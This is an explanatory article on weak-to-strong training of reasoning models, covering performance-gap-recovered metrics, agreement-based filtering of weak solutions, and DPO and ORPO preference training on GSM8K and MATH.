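# How strong reasoning models refine and filter their own training data after weak supervision

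## What problem do these training schemes address?

Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable language model (the weak model) to supervise a more capable one (the strong model). The weak model writes solutions to a set of questions. Some of the solutions are right and many may be wrong, but none are labeled as either. The strong model trains on them, with the goal of outperforming the weak model. In two-stage schemes based on this idea, the strong model also helps select the solutions it learns from and later judges its own answers.

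Many datasets come with gold answers, which are reference answers known to be correct. Developers can then train a model on its own solutions after discarding those with a wrong result. Where gold answers are missing, they can often train the model on solutions from a better one. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) studies the less common case in which neither is available. Its main strong model was Llama2-70b, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and most of its questions came from two standard collections: GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains much harder competition problems.

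A strong model in this position can do more than its ordinary behaviour shows. Llama2-70b answered 18% of GSM8K questions correctly with no worked examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning (further training) on 7,000 gold solutions, it answered about 72% correctly, a figure calculated from the ratios Yang and colleagues report. Seven thousand word problems are probably too few to teach a model arithmetic, so much of the improvement presumably came from ability that the model already had but did not use under plain prompting.

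### A small model in the supervisor's place

These training schemes address a worry that people may not be able to supervise AI systems that outperform them. Developers shape chatbots largely by having people rate outputs and training the model to produce more of what they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad, but someone reviewing a million lines of intricate code may not be able to. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied an analogy to this problem, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the system that outperforms people.

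They split each text dataset in half. On one half they fine-tuned the small model with correct labels, and the small model then labelled the other half, mistakes included. The large model trained on those labels. As a yardstick, another copy of the large model trained on correct labels. The test accuracy of the small model is the weak floor, and the test accuracy of the yardstick copy is the strong ceiling. (The name is slightly misleading, since a strong model trained in some other way can exceed it.) The performance gap recovered, or PGR, locates the result between the two:

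PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak floor) / (strong ceiling − weak floor)

A PGR of 1 means that weak supervision did as well as correct labels, and 0 means that the strong model only matched its supervisor. PGR is negative if the strong model did worse than its supervisor.

One of their side experiments, on image classification, shows how PGR is calculated. The weak model was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A much better vision model reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels. It therefore gained 64.2 − 56.6 = 7.6 points out of an available 74.9 − 56.6 = 18.3, which is a PGR of 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%. A smaller vision model reached only 63.7% with correct labels and 60.7% with AlexNet's, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because PGR measures the share of each model's own gap that was recovered.

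Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family in their main experiments. On 22 text-classification datasets, the largest strong models often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest weak models to over 40% when the two models were close in size. Recovery was usually around 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. The strong models nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended heavily on the task. None of these tasks required a written chain of reasoning.

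### Bringing out ability and copying mistakes

Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a model can outperform its supervisor because the weak labels mainly indicate what the task is. A large model may already represent the difference between, say, a valid and an invalid inference, and imperfect labels can be enough to make it use that distinction, even on questions where the label was wrong.

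But the training objective rewards the strong model for reproducing the weak model's labels, including the errors. With unlimited data, a strong model that fitted the labels perfectly would do no better than the weak model, which means a PGR of zero. In practice, how much the strong model copies the errors seems to depend on what kind they are. Random errors are hard to predict from the question, so the model can learn little from them, but it can learn a regular mistake like any other pattern. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model overlooks the word "twice" and answers 15 instead of 25. If a weak model often makes this mistake, the strong model can learn it from the weak model's solutions.

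Burns and colleagues found signs of copying. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's test accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the text datasets, PGR was about 15 percentage points higher at the best stopping point than at the end of training, but finding that point requires correct labels. The strong models' rate of agreement with their supervisors was also often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers.

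Larger strong models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging, but the trend may not hold when the supervisors are human. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human text and may predict human mistakes easily, whereas the strong models in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models. Burns and colleagues raise this concern. They also note that the pretraining data may already have contained something close to the test tasks, which would make the ability to do them unusually easy to bring out.

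### The confidence loss and its limits

Their best remedy for copying on the text datasets was an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that pulls the strong model towards its own current prediction. Each question has two possible labels, 0 and 1. Write *f* for the probability that the strong model gives to label 1, *w* for the weak model's probability, and *h* for the strong model's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the predicted probability matches the target. The loss is

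L = (1 − α) · CE(*f*, *w*) + α · CE(*f*, *h*)

which amounts to training on a single blended target, (1 − α)·*w* + α·*h*. Suppose the weak model puts 0.3 on label 1 while the strong model's prediction rounds to 1. At α = 0 the target is 0.3, and the strong model learns to agree with the weak one. At α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and training now reinforces the disagreement. Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training, so that the weak labels set the direction early on. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest strong models and 0.5 for the others.

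With the smallest weak model and the largest strong model, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller strong models, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Later tests have shown weaker results. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement, using much older GPT-2 models and a lower weight of 0.2. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared several modifications and reported that only a variant of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

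None of this transfers directly to written solutions. Yang and colleagues note that the loss suits tasks with a fixed set of labels and does not naturally extend to open-ended generation. With two labels, rounding *f* gives a definite label. But a maths problem can have many correct written solutions. For the roommates problem, one solution sets up an equation and another doubles ten and adds five. The model spreads its probability over all of them. As *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (2025) points out, a low probability for the top output may then mean only that the model has found several valid ones. Pulling the model towards its single most likely text would reward a particular wording rather than the correct answer, 25.

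Rounding is also technically hard to apply to competition problems. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of each batch fell on each side, because the two labels were equally common in their data. They say this balancing is practical only with a small number of classes, and there is no such proportion to work from for the possible answers to a competition problem.

### Where plain fine-tuning fails

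Without the confidence loss, the obvious alternative is to fine-tune the strong model on all of the weak model's outputs, which Yang and colleagues call full weak fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Gemma-2b, one of their weak models, on 6,000 MATH problems with gold solutions and used it to generate solutions to another 6,000. They then fine-tuned Llama2-70b on all of the generated solutions. Gemma-2b scored 11.6% on the test set, while Llama2-70b scored 10.0% despite having about thirty-five times as many parameters.

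The test set has 500 questions, so the scores correspond to 58 and 50 correct answers, and a difference of eight could easily be chance. The absence of any gain is harder to attribute to chance, since the reported ratios imply a strong ceiling of 17.8%, or 89 correct answers. The PGR is −8/31, about −26%. This was the worst of six cases, and full weak fine-tuning had a PGR between 8% and 22% with the other combinations of weak model and dataset.

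A diagnostic run suggests that the wrong solutions hurt training. Only 644 of Gemma-2b's 6,000 solutions reached the correct final answer. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-70b on those 644 alone, it scored 15.6%, well above its score after training on the full set. This filtering doesn't solve the original problem, because it requires the gold answers. But the result does suggest that the weak model's output contained most of what the strong model needed, mixed with roughly eight times as much faulty material.

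These results from 2023 and 2024 are now dated. In 2024, Yang and colleagues observed that the newer Llama3-70b could largely show its ability on GSM8K and MATH from examples in the prompt, with little or nothing to gain from further training. The general problem remains with newer models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of only 0.23. AI agents reached 0.97 on the same task, but when the team tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production-scale model, the improvement was within the noise. Those were again tasks with two labels. For reasoning tasks, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards that a model derives from its own outputs.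 Some models learned under these conditions and others merely memorized. How well a model's intermediate steps supported its final answer before that training began helped predict which would happen.

### Letting the strong model supply some of the labels

If wrong solutions cause the trouble and nobody can check them, the strong model's own answers are one of the few remaining sources of information. Language models generate text with some randomness, so the same question can yield different solutions each time. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem and eight of them end in 4.2. A majority vote picks the most frequent final answer, 4.2, and the model's confidence is the share of its solutions that give that answer, 0.8. This confidence is different from the label probability in the confidence loss. The vote counts only final answers, so it groups together solutions that are worded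 differently but reach the same result. This removes the difficulty that a problem can have many valid written solutions.

A pseudo-label is an answer treated as correct for training although nobody has checked it. Self-training means training a model on pseudo-labels that it produced itself, once or in repeated rounds. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes the extra term in the confidence loss as a self-training loss, so the confidence loss already includes a little self-training.

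A confidence of 0.8 means only that the model's solutions agree with one another, and they may agree on a mistake. Still, on a maths task that Wen and colleagues built, their agents discovered that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. The team counted this as a shortcut because it did not use the weak model, and the same concern applies to any weak-to-strong scheme that relies on voting.

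Yang and colleagues use both the weak and the strong model. In stage one, the strong model writes its own solutions, and fine-tuning uses only the questions on which its final answer matches the weak model's. In stage two, the improved strong model answers each training question several times and takes its majority answer as a pseudo-label if its confidence is high enough. It then pairs a solution that has this answer with one that does not, and preference optimization makes the first more likely relative to the second. The scheme takes a lot of computation. At ten samples per question, stage two requires generating 70,000 solutions for GSM8K alone. *Trust Functions* (2026) also objects that multi-stage methods of this general type often need several teachers, repeated querying or complicated pipelines.

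## How does the first stage choose which weak solutions to learn from?

The first stage of Yang and colleagues' scheme keeps the questions on which the weak and strong models give the same final answer. This filter, which they call final answer consistency, ignores the reasoning that led to the answers.

The weak model, already fine-tuned on gold solutions to other questions, first solves every training question (7,000 on GSM8K). The strong model, Llama2-70b, has not yet been trained on the task, so Yang and colleagues use in-context learning (ICL), which means showing a model a few worked examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They pick four of the weak model's solutions at random, put them in the prompt and have the strong model solve the same training questions.

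Nobody checks whether the four example solutions in the prompt are correct. Gemma-2b, Google's two-billion-parameter model, writes them and gets about a quarter of GSM8K questions right, so typically three of the four are wrong. With such a prompt, Llama2-70b still answered 56.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 18% without examples. The examples seem mainly to show what a solution should look like. The choice of examples still matters, since a more carefully selected set raised accuracy to 64.1%. Yang and colleagues leave open how to find such a set without gold answers.

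Every question now has two solutions. Yang and colleagues drop the question if the final answers differ, as when the weak model says that John has 15 roommates and the strong model says 25. If the answers match, they keep both solutions. This produces two training sets with the same questions and final answers, one containing the weak model's solutions and the other the strong model's. Yang and colleagues then train three copies of Llama2-70b: a weak-solutions model on the first set, an own-solutions model on the second, and a mixed model on both.

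### Why agreement is evidence of correctness

A word problem has one correct answer and a great many wrong ones, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will seldom arrive at the same wrong number. A short calculation shows how much this helps. Write pw for the probability that the weak model is right, ps for the probability that the strong model is right, and c for the chance that two wrong answers coincide. If the models' errors are independent, both are right with probability pw·ps, and then they always agree. Both are wrong with probability (1 − pw)(1 − ps), and then they agree a fraction c of the time. If only one is right, they disagree. Therefore

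P(correct | agree) = pw·ps / (pw·ps + (1 − pw)(1 − ps)·c)

For Gemma-2b on GSM8K, the weak model's accuracy pw is about 0.25 and the strong model's accuracy ps is about 0.56. Both models are right on 14% of questions and both are wrong on 33%. Yang and colleagues report that 88% of the agreed answers were correct, compared with about 25% of all the weak model's answers. This implies that c, the chance that two wrong answers match, is about 6%, since 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.33 × 0.06) is roughly 0.88.

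The result depends heavily on c. If c were 30%, only about 59% of the agreed answers would be correct. Multiple-choice questions with four options would put c close to that level, because two wrong answers picked at random from three match a third of the time. Shared habits would also raise c. If both models tend to overlook the word "twice", they will agree on 15 roommates and the mistake will pass the filter. The models could come to share such habits through the four examples in the prompt, since the weak model wrote them.

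The calculation makes two assumptions. It uses test-set accuracies in place of accuracies on the training questions, which is probably harmless because neither model had trained on those questions when it answered them. It also assumes that the models' errors are independent, which can't be quite right, since some questions are easier than others for any model. At the opposite extreme, the strong model solves every question that the weak model solves. Both are then right on 25% of questions and both wrong on 44%, and the reported 88% implies a c of about 8%. This changes the estimate of c only a little, but it raises the number of surviving questions from about 1,100 of the 7,000 to about 2,000. Such overlap also tilts the kept set towards easy questions.

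A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, examine up to 1,000 solutions from each set and accept only those with no error in any step. When Gemma-2b was the weak model, about 73% of the kept GSM8K solutions passed, whichever model wrote them, and around 15% had a correct answer but a mistake in the steps. Across all three weak models, 88% to 92% of the kept GSM8K solutions had correct answers, and 73% to 80% passed GPT-4o's check.

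### What the filter gained on GSM8K

The other two weak models were Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, each with about seven billion parameters. The table gives test accuracy in percent after two rounds of the first stage. The strong ceiling was 71.95%.

| Weak model | Weak floor | Full weak fine-tuning | Best first-stage model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 29.04 | 60.12 (own solutions) | 56.03 |
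| Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 42.38 | 63.76 (own solutions) | 62.62 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 61.33 | 68.39 (mixed) | 68.39 |

The best models recovered between 71% and 79% of the performance gap, far more than full weak fine-tuning did. Not all of this improvement came from the filter, since the strong model had already reached 56.5% when prompted with Gemma-2b's examples.

The effect of selecting by agreement is easiest to see in the weak-solutions model, which differs from full weak fine-tuning only in which weak solutions it trains on. After one round with Gemma-2b, this model scored 42.9%, about 14 points more than full weak fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues used gold answers to select the weak solutions instead, the score was 46.4%. Agreement therefore achieved about 80% of the improvement that gold answers did. The share was about 96% with Llama2-7b and 74% with Mistral-7b. This is a good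 result for a filter that needs no human labour.

The source of the solutions mattered at least as much. With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the model trained for one round on its own solutions scored 59.2%, 16 points above the model trained on weak solutions, although both trained on the same questions with the same final answers and nearly the same step-level accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own writing. The format of the solutions may also matter.

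### The second round and the choice of the mixed model

On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues repeat the procedure once, with the weak-solutions model in place of the weak model and the own-solutions model in place of the strong one. Each solves all 7,000 questions, this time without examples in the prompt. They again keep the questions on which the two models agree, and train three copies of the original Llama2-70b on the new solutions. Gemma-2b affects this round only through the models it helped to train.

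The gains were modest. With Gemma-2b as the original supervisor, the own-solutions model improved from 59.2% to 60.1%, or twelve more correct answers on a test of 1,319 questions, and the mixed model improved from 53.2% to 56.0%. Yang and colleagues justify the second comparison by noting that the two models learned from different sources. But both are copies of Llama2-70b trained on identical final answers, so their mistakes are probably less independent than those of the original pair. Yang and colleagues also warn that repeating the process can lower performance if the data are poor or the model overfits.

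They then pass the mixed model on to the second stage, even though it scored four points below the own-solutions model. Those scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment and so produces one solution per question. For pass@10, the model instead samples ten solutions with some randomness, and a question counts as solved if at least one is correct. The mixed model reached 85.1% on this measure and the own-solutions model 80.1%. The mixed model also had the highest pass@10 with the other two weak models on GSM8K.

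The likely reason is variety. Yang and colleagues sampled ten solutions per question from the two models trained under Llama2-7b and grouped those with closely overlapping wording. All ten solutions fell into one group on 37% of questions for the own-solutions model, compared with 8% for the mixed model. The mixed model produced four or more groups on 59% of questions, compared with 17% for the own-solutions model. Overlap in wording is a crude test of whether two solutions reason differently, but the gap is large. Yang and colleagues want this variety because the second stage contrasts preferred with rejected solutions, which is of little use when the solutions are nearly identical.

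Computing pass@10 requires gold answers, so a developer without them could not confirm that the mixed model was the better choice. Grouping solutions by wording is the more useful check in practice because it does not need gold answers.

### When both models are usually wrong

Filtering is harder on the competition problems in MATH. The weak models scored between 4.4% and 13.6%, and Llama2-70b reached only about 12% when prompted with their solutions. Both models therefore get most questions wrong, and on any of these their wrong answers can match. With pw = 0.11, ps = 0.13 and c still at 6%, the formula predicts that only about 24% of agreed answers are correct.

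The two models also rarely agreed. They did so on 448 of the 6,000 questions with Gemma-2b and 584 with Mistral-7b. Yang and colleagues judged this too few to train on, so they added randomly chosen questions on which the models had disagreed, bringing the totals to 1,000 and 2,000. They added none to the Llama2-7b training set.

Of the reported accuracies of the MATH sets, only the 46% for Llama2-7b reflects agreement alone. The figures for Gemma-2b (30% to 32%) and Mistral-7b (about 25%) are not directly comparable with it, so the low figure for Mistral-7b doesn't show that the best weak model is the worst one to pair with the strong model.

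Other figures suggest that roughly 59% of Gemma-2b's 448 agreed answers were correct. Gemma-2b solved 644 of the 6,000 questions. If 266 of those correct answers were among the 448, the other 378 would be among the 5,552 disagreements, and a random draw of 552 disagreements would include about 38 of them. The padded set of 1,000 would then contain about 304 correct weak solutions, which matches the reported 30.4%. The same reasoning gives about 63% for Mistral-7b.

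Both estimates are far above the formula's 24%, and much of the gap arises because the formula assumes the models are independent. Independent models with these accuracies would both be right on about 80 questions, but the estimate is 266. On hard material, the filter seems to work largely because both models can solve the same small group of easier problems.

It is unclear whether the padding helped. With Gemma-2b, the own-solutions model improved from 11.4% to 15.6% after padding, and with Mistral-7b it fell from 15.6% to 13.6%, a difference of ten answers on the 500-question test. Some scores may also be mislabeled. In an appendix table that lists greedy accuracy next to pass@10, the MATH scores for Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b are swapped compared with the main chart. The second-stage results and PGR figures fit the chart, so the error is probably in the table. Two of the scores for Mistral-7b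 without padding are also identical to scores for Gemma-2b with padding, which may be chance or part of the same mix-up.

Yang and colleagues also tested newer models on OlympicArena, a collection of olympiad-level questions from several disciplines. Llama3-8b-instruct supervised Llama3-70b, and the two agreed on 746 of 6,020 questions. After one round, the weak-solutions model scored 12.8% and full weak fine-tuning scored 12.5%, a difference of one question on a test of 313. The own-solutions model scored only 9.6%. The mixed model scored 11.8% after two rounds, the same as the weak model, so the first stage produced no measurable gain in the model that went on to the second. When prompted with weak examples, Llama3-70b had answered only 8.6% of the test questions correctly, fewer than the weak model. Its solutions were therefore a poor source of training data and a poor check on the weak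 model's solutions.

### The case for refining labels before training

A strong model can read mostly wrong examples and then write better solutions than the ones it read. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical explanation for this in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, while Yang and colleagues were running their experiments.

One approach treats a pretrained model as a mixture of several ways of responding, called concepts. Fine-tuning aims to make the model always use one desired concept, which the weak model already uses but carries out badly. In the main example, the concept is talking like a pirate. Falcon-7B, a small model instructed to talk this way, was asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5 was then given other weak answers as examples and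 answered the same question, keeping the style and correctly naming Paul Newman.

Training directly on the weak answers teaches the style and the errors together. Somerstep and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error in a simplified linear setting. Write A for the squared bias of the weak model, B for the squared bias of the strong model before training, and η for how firmly training holds the strong model to its starting point. The expected error is at least

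(A + η²·B) / (1 + η)²

plus a term that is never negative. At η = 0, all of the weak model's bias remains. As η grows, the strong model's original bias takes over. If A and B are equal, the best choice is η = 1, and half of the bias is still there. This holds for systematic errors. If the weak model's errors are pure noise, training on its labels introduces no bias but needs more data.

Other theorists, working from different assumptions, reach more favorable conclusions about plain weak training, and some of the disagreement is about how much it can improve the strong model. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for another simplified model that if pretraining has brought the strong model close enough to the right solution, accuracy first improves and then stalls at a level set by the weak supervisor's bias.

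Relabelling avoids the trade-off because the examples only have to show which concept is wanted, and a wrong solution can do this. The answer of 15 roommates is false, but the text around it still looks like a worked maths problem rather than a news article. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the error from picking the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, though more slowly when the weak model is worse. If each example halved the weight on wrong concepts, four examples would reduce it to a sixteenth. The proof assumes that the strong model already contains the desired concept and that it treats the examples as independent of one another, which Somerstep and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

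This theory supports the step in which the strong model writes its own solutions, but not the agreement filter, because all the refined labels in the theory are used for training.

Somerstep and colleagues also tested relabelling on the weak GSM8K and MATH solutions from Yang and colleagues. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on these solutions often made it worse, while fine-tuning it on relabelled solutions made it better. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, also did better with relabelled solutions than with weak ones, but it improved little on its original performance. Somerstep and colleagues argue that a strong model should be compared with its own original performance, not just with the weak model. By that standard, a strong model that already performs well has little room to improve.

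### What relabelling leaves behind

The later paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), reaches a less optimistic conclusion. It shows that relabelled data generally keep an error that adding training questions cannot remove. Suppose the strong model, after reading the examples, uses the desired concept 90% of the time. Then one refined label in ten comes from some other concept, and a model trained on the labels learns this mixture of concepts, which more questions only make it reproduce more precisely.

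The earlier theorem already allowed for this, since the error it describes depends on the number of examples in the prompt, not the number of questions. The newer analysis also accounts for the possibility that the weak model's bias leads the strong model to infer the wrong concept from the examples. Neither analysis covers the later step of using agreement with the weak model to decide which refined labels to keep, so the result limits only one step of the first stage.

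For comparison, Somerstep and colleagues construct an idealized procedure that does converge on the desired behaviour. It estimates the strong model's separate concepts from its outputs, uses the weak data to identify the desired one, and combines the two. In a small test with a persona, they sorted the strong model's answers into clusters and trained it only on the cluster closest to the weak answers. The model learned the persona and kept its accuracy. Training on the weak answers themselves reduced accuracy, while relabelling preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona.

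Like final answer consistency, the clustering test uses the weak model to choose among outputs that the strong model wrote. But the persona test had two clearly different styles to separate, whereas correct and incorrect solutions to a maths problem can look almost the same. Somerstep and colleagues say their procedure may not be practical for mathematical reasoning.

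## How does the strong model build contrastive pairs from its own judgements?

The agreement filter discards most of the weak model's mistakes. The second stage of Yang and colleagues' scheme returns to the full set of training questions and uses those mistakes as examples of what to avoid. Its training data are contrastive pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected solution to the same question.

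The starting point is the mixed model, the copy of Llama2-70b that trained on solutions from both sources. For every training question, the procedure is:

1. Sample ten solutions from the mixed model at temperature 1.0, a setting at which it draws each word or word fragment with exactly the probability it assigns to it.
2. Take the majority answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Drop the question if the mixed model's confidence is below 0.6, meaning that fewer than six samples gave this answer.
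4. Compare the pseudo-label with the weak model's answer. If they match, the weak solution is preferred, and the rejected solution is a random pick from the samples with a different answer. If they differ, the weak solution is rejected, and the preferred solution is a random pick from the samples with the majority answer.

The mixed model then trains on the pairs for one pass, using either DPO or ORPO.

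In the roommates problem, the weak model answers 15 and the mixed model's majority answer is 25. One of the samples that reach 25 becomes the preferred solution, and the weak model's solution becomes the rejected one. The two solutions diverge at the step where the word "twice" matters, so the pair targets that mistake. If the weak model had answered 25, its solution would have been preferred, and the rejected one would have come from any samples that gave a different answer.

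The weak model has less influence here than in the first stage, where a different answer from it was enough to remove a question. Now the mixed model's vote alone determines which answer counts as correct, and the weak model's answer only determines which side of the pair its solution goes on. If most of the samples had overlooked "twice" and the weak model had not, training would have pushed the model away from the correct solution.

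### When there is nothing to reject

When all ten samples match the weak answer, there is no solution to reject. Yang and colleagues do not say what happens to such questions. The obvious choice is to skip them, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) do in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, a similar method that sorts a model's samples by whether they match the gold answers.

Skipping questions where all ten samples match the weak answer probably loses little, since the strong model already answers them reliably, but it changes the mix of pairs. If each sample has a 95% chance of giving the majority answer, all ten agree about 60% of the time, so unanimity should be common on easy questions. A unanimous vote still produces a pair when the weak model disagrees, because the weak solution can be rejected. Suppose 100 questions pass the confidence threshold, the weak answer matches on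 40 of them, and the vote is unanimous on 25 of those 40. That leaves 15 pairs in which the weak solution is preferred and 60 in which it is rejected. With a weak model as inaccurate as Gemma-2b, the weak solutions would serve mainly as examples of errors.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many pairs of each kind there were or what share of the pseudo-labels were correct, which makes several of their results harder to interpret.

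### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO for training on human preferences between two outputs. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict the preferences and then used reinforcement learning to maximize its scores. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. For one pair, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

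Here x is the question, y⁺ the preferred solution and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole solution y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, presumably the mixed model before the second stage. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger constant β keeps the model closer to the reference copy.

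The formula comes from a standard model of choice, in which each output has a score and the probability of preferring one output to another is σ of the difference in scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that β · log(π/π_ref) can replace the score. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred solution relative to the rejected one, and pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence.

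But the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred solution and halves that of the rejected one. The ratio between them quadruples. It also quadruples if the preferred solution falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth. DPO assigns the same loss to both outcomes, although in the second case the model is now less likely to write the solution it was supposed to learn.

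### What ORPO adds

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine the contrast with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred solution:

L = −log P(y⁺|x) − λ · log σ( log [odds(y⁺|x) / odds(y⁻|x)] )

odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

P(y|x) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words or word fragments in the solution, so a long solution does not score badly just for being long. The weight λ sets the strength of the contrast. Because the method uses no reference copy, each training step needs half as many passes through a model as in DPO, a useful reduction for a model with 70 billion parameters.

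The first term is the supervised term. If P is 0.8 for the preferred solution and 0.6 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1.5, their ratio is 2.67, and the contrast contributes 0.32 before weighting. If the two values of P fall to 0.7 and 0.467, the odds ratio and the contrast stay the same, but the supervised term rises from 0.22 to 0.36, so ORPO penalizes a kind of joint decline that DPO does not.

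The contrast is also needed. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred chat replies and found that the rejected replies became more likely too, presumably because the two kinds of reply are similar. When they added the contrast term, the rejected replies became less likely, while the likelihood of the preferred ones rose about as much as before.

These experiments used chat data and models of at most seven billion parameters, so ORPO was untested on maths problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. In the same experiments, replies to the same prompt were more alike after ORPO than after DPO, clearly for one of the two models tested and only slightly for the other. This could matter to anyone who wants to repeat the second stage, because a model with less varied samples would yield fewer minority solutions for the next round of pairs.

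### Gains on GSM8K, mixed results on MATH

The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the change from the mixed model in brackets.

| Task | Weak model | Mixed model | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 56.03 | 64.52 (+8.49) | 63.91 (+7.88) |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 62.62 | 66.19 (+3.57) | 68.16 (+5.54) |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 68.39 | 70.96 (+2.57) | 72.18 (+3.79) |
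| MATH | Gemma-2b | 14.20 | 11.60 (−2.60) | 16.00 (+1.80) |
| MATH | Llama2-7b | 14.00 | 12.00 (−2.00) | 15.00 (+1.00) |
| MATH | Mistral-7b | 14.80 | 13.40 (−1.40) | 17.00 (+2.20) |

All six GSM8K scores improved, by between 34 and 112 questions on a test of 1,319. The largest gain, about 8.5 points, came from the mixed model with Gemma-2b as supervisor. About four of those points only brought it level with the own-solutions model, the best from the first stage at 60.12%, and the other 4.4 improved on that score. The better of the two methods recovered 84% of the performance gap with Gemma-2b, 90% with Llama2-7b and 102% with Mistral-7b, where the model passed the strong ceiling of 71.95% by only three questions.

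Out of 500 MATH questions, the strong model answered 13 fewer correctly after DPO with Gemma-2b as its weak supervisor, 10 fewer with Llama2-7b and 7 fewer with Mistral-7b. After ORPO, it answered 9, 5 and 11 more correctly, respectively. The standard error of a single score near 15% is about eight questions, so none of these changes is convincing alone. The difference between the methods is clearer, with ORPO ahead by 22, 15 and 18 questions. After DPO, the strong model scored the same as its supervisor with Gemma-2b and one question lower with Mistral-7b, so in both cases it had lost its entire gain over the weak model.

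ORPO had an advantage unrelated to its formula, because Yang and colleagues tried three values for its main setting (0.1, 0.5 and 1.0) and mention no such search for DPO. They don't say which data they used to choose among them. If they compared scores on the test set, picking the best run could explain part of a gain of five to eleven questions.

### Why did DPO lower accuracy on MATH?

Yang and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to a lack of regularization in the DPO loss, meaning that nothing in it stops the preferred solutions from becoming less likely. They give this explanation in a footnote citing three earlier papers and do not test it. ORPO's better scores fit the explanation, but unlike DPO, ORPO also uses odds, adjusts for length and has no reference copy, and Yang and colleagues ran it at three times the learning rate.

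The best cited evidence is a direct comparison by Pang and colleagues. They built pairs from GSM8K samples by Llama-2-70b-chat, a relative of the strong model here, and added the human-written solution to the preferred side. They used gold answers to determine which samples were correct. The model's accuracy started at 55.6%. Plain DPO raised it to 61.8%, fine-tuning on the preferred solutions alone to 65.2%, and DPO with a supervised term to 73.1%. Both DPO runs used the same pairs, so the supervised term caused the difference of about 11 points. The preferred solutions became less likely during plain DPO but more likely with the supervised term.

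The two other cited papers also report problems with DPO. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) found that DPO pushed the scores of preferred solutions below zero, meaning the model was less likely to produce them than the reference copy was. Two alternative methods kept the scores positive and performed better. *ChatGLM-Math* (2024) reports that DPO alone made training unstable, so its developers added a supervised term.

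This is good evidence that a supervised term helps, but the lack of one doesn't fully explain the MATH results. Without that term, plain DPO still improved on its starting point by six points in Pang and colleagues' comparison, and it raised all three GSM8K scores in the table above. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) even reports a gain of 5.6 points on MATH from a variant of DPO, and it describes the harm from falling probabilities as something researchers believe rather than as an established fact.

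In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the mixed model is right less often on MATH than on GSM8K. Its accuracy on MATH is 14%, so many of its majority answers are probably wrong, even above the confidence threshold. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that MATH's difficulty impairs the model's judgement and introduces errors into the training data. The two causes may work together, since a supervised term could make training more tolerant of bad pairs.

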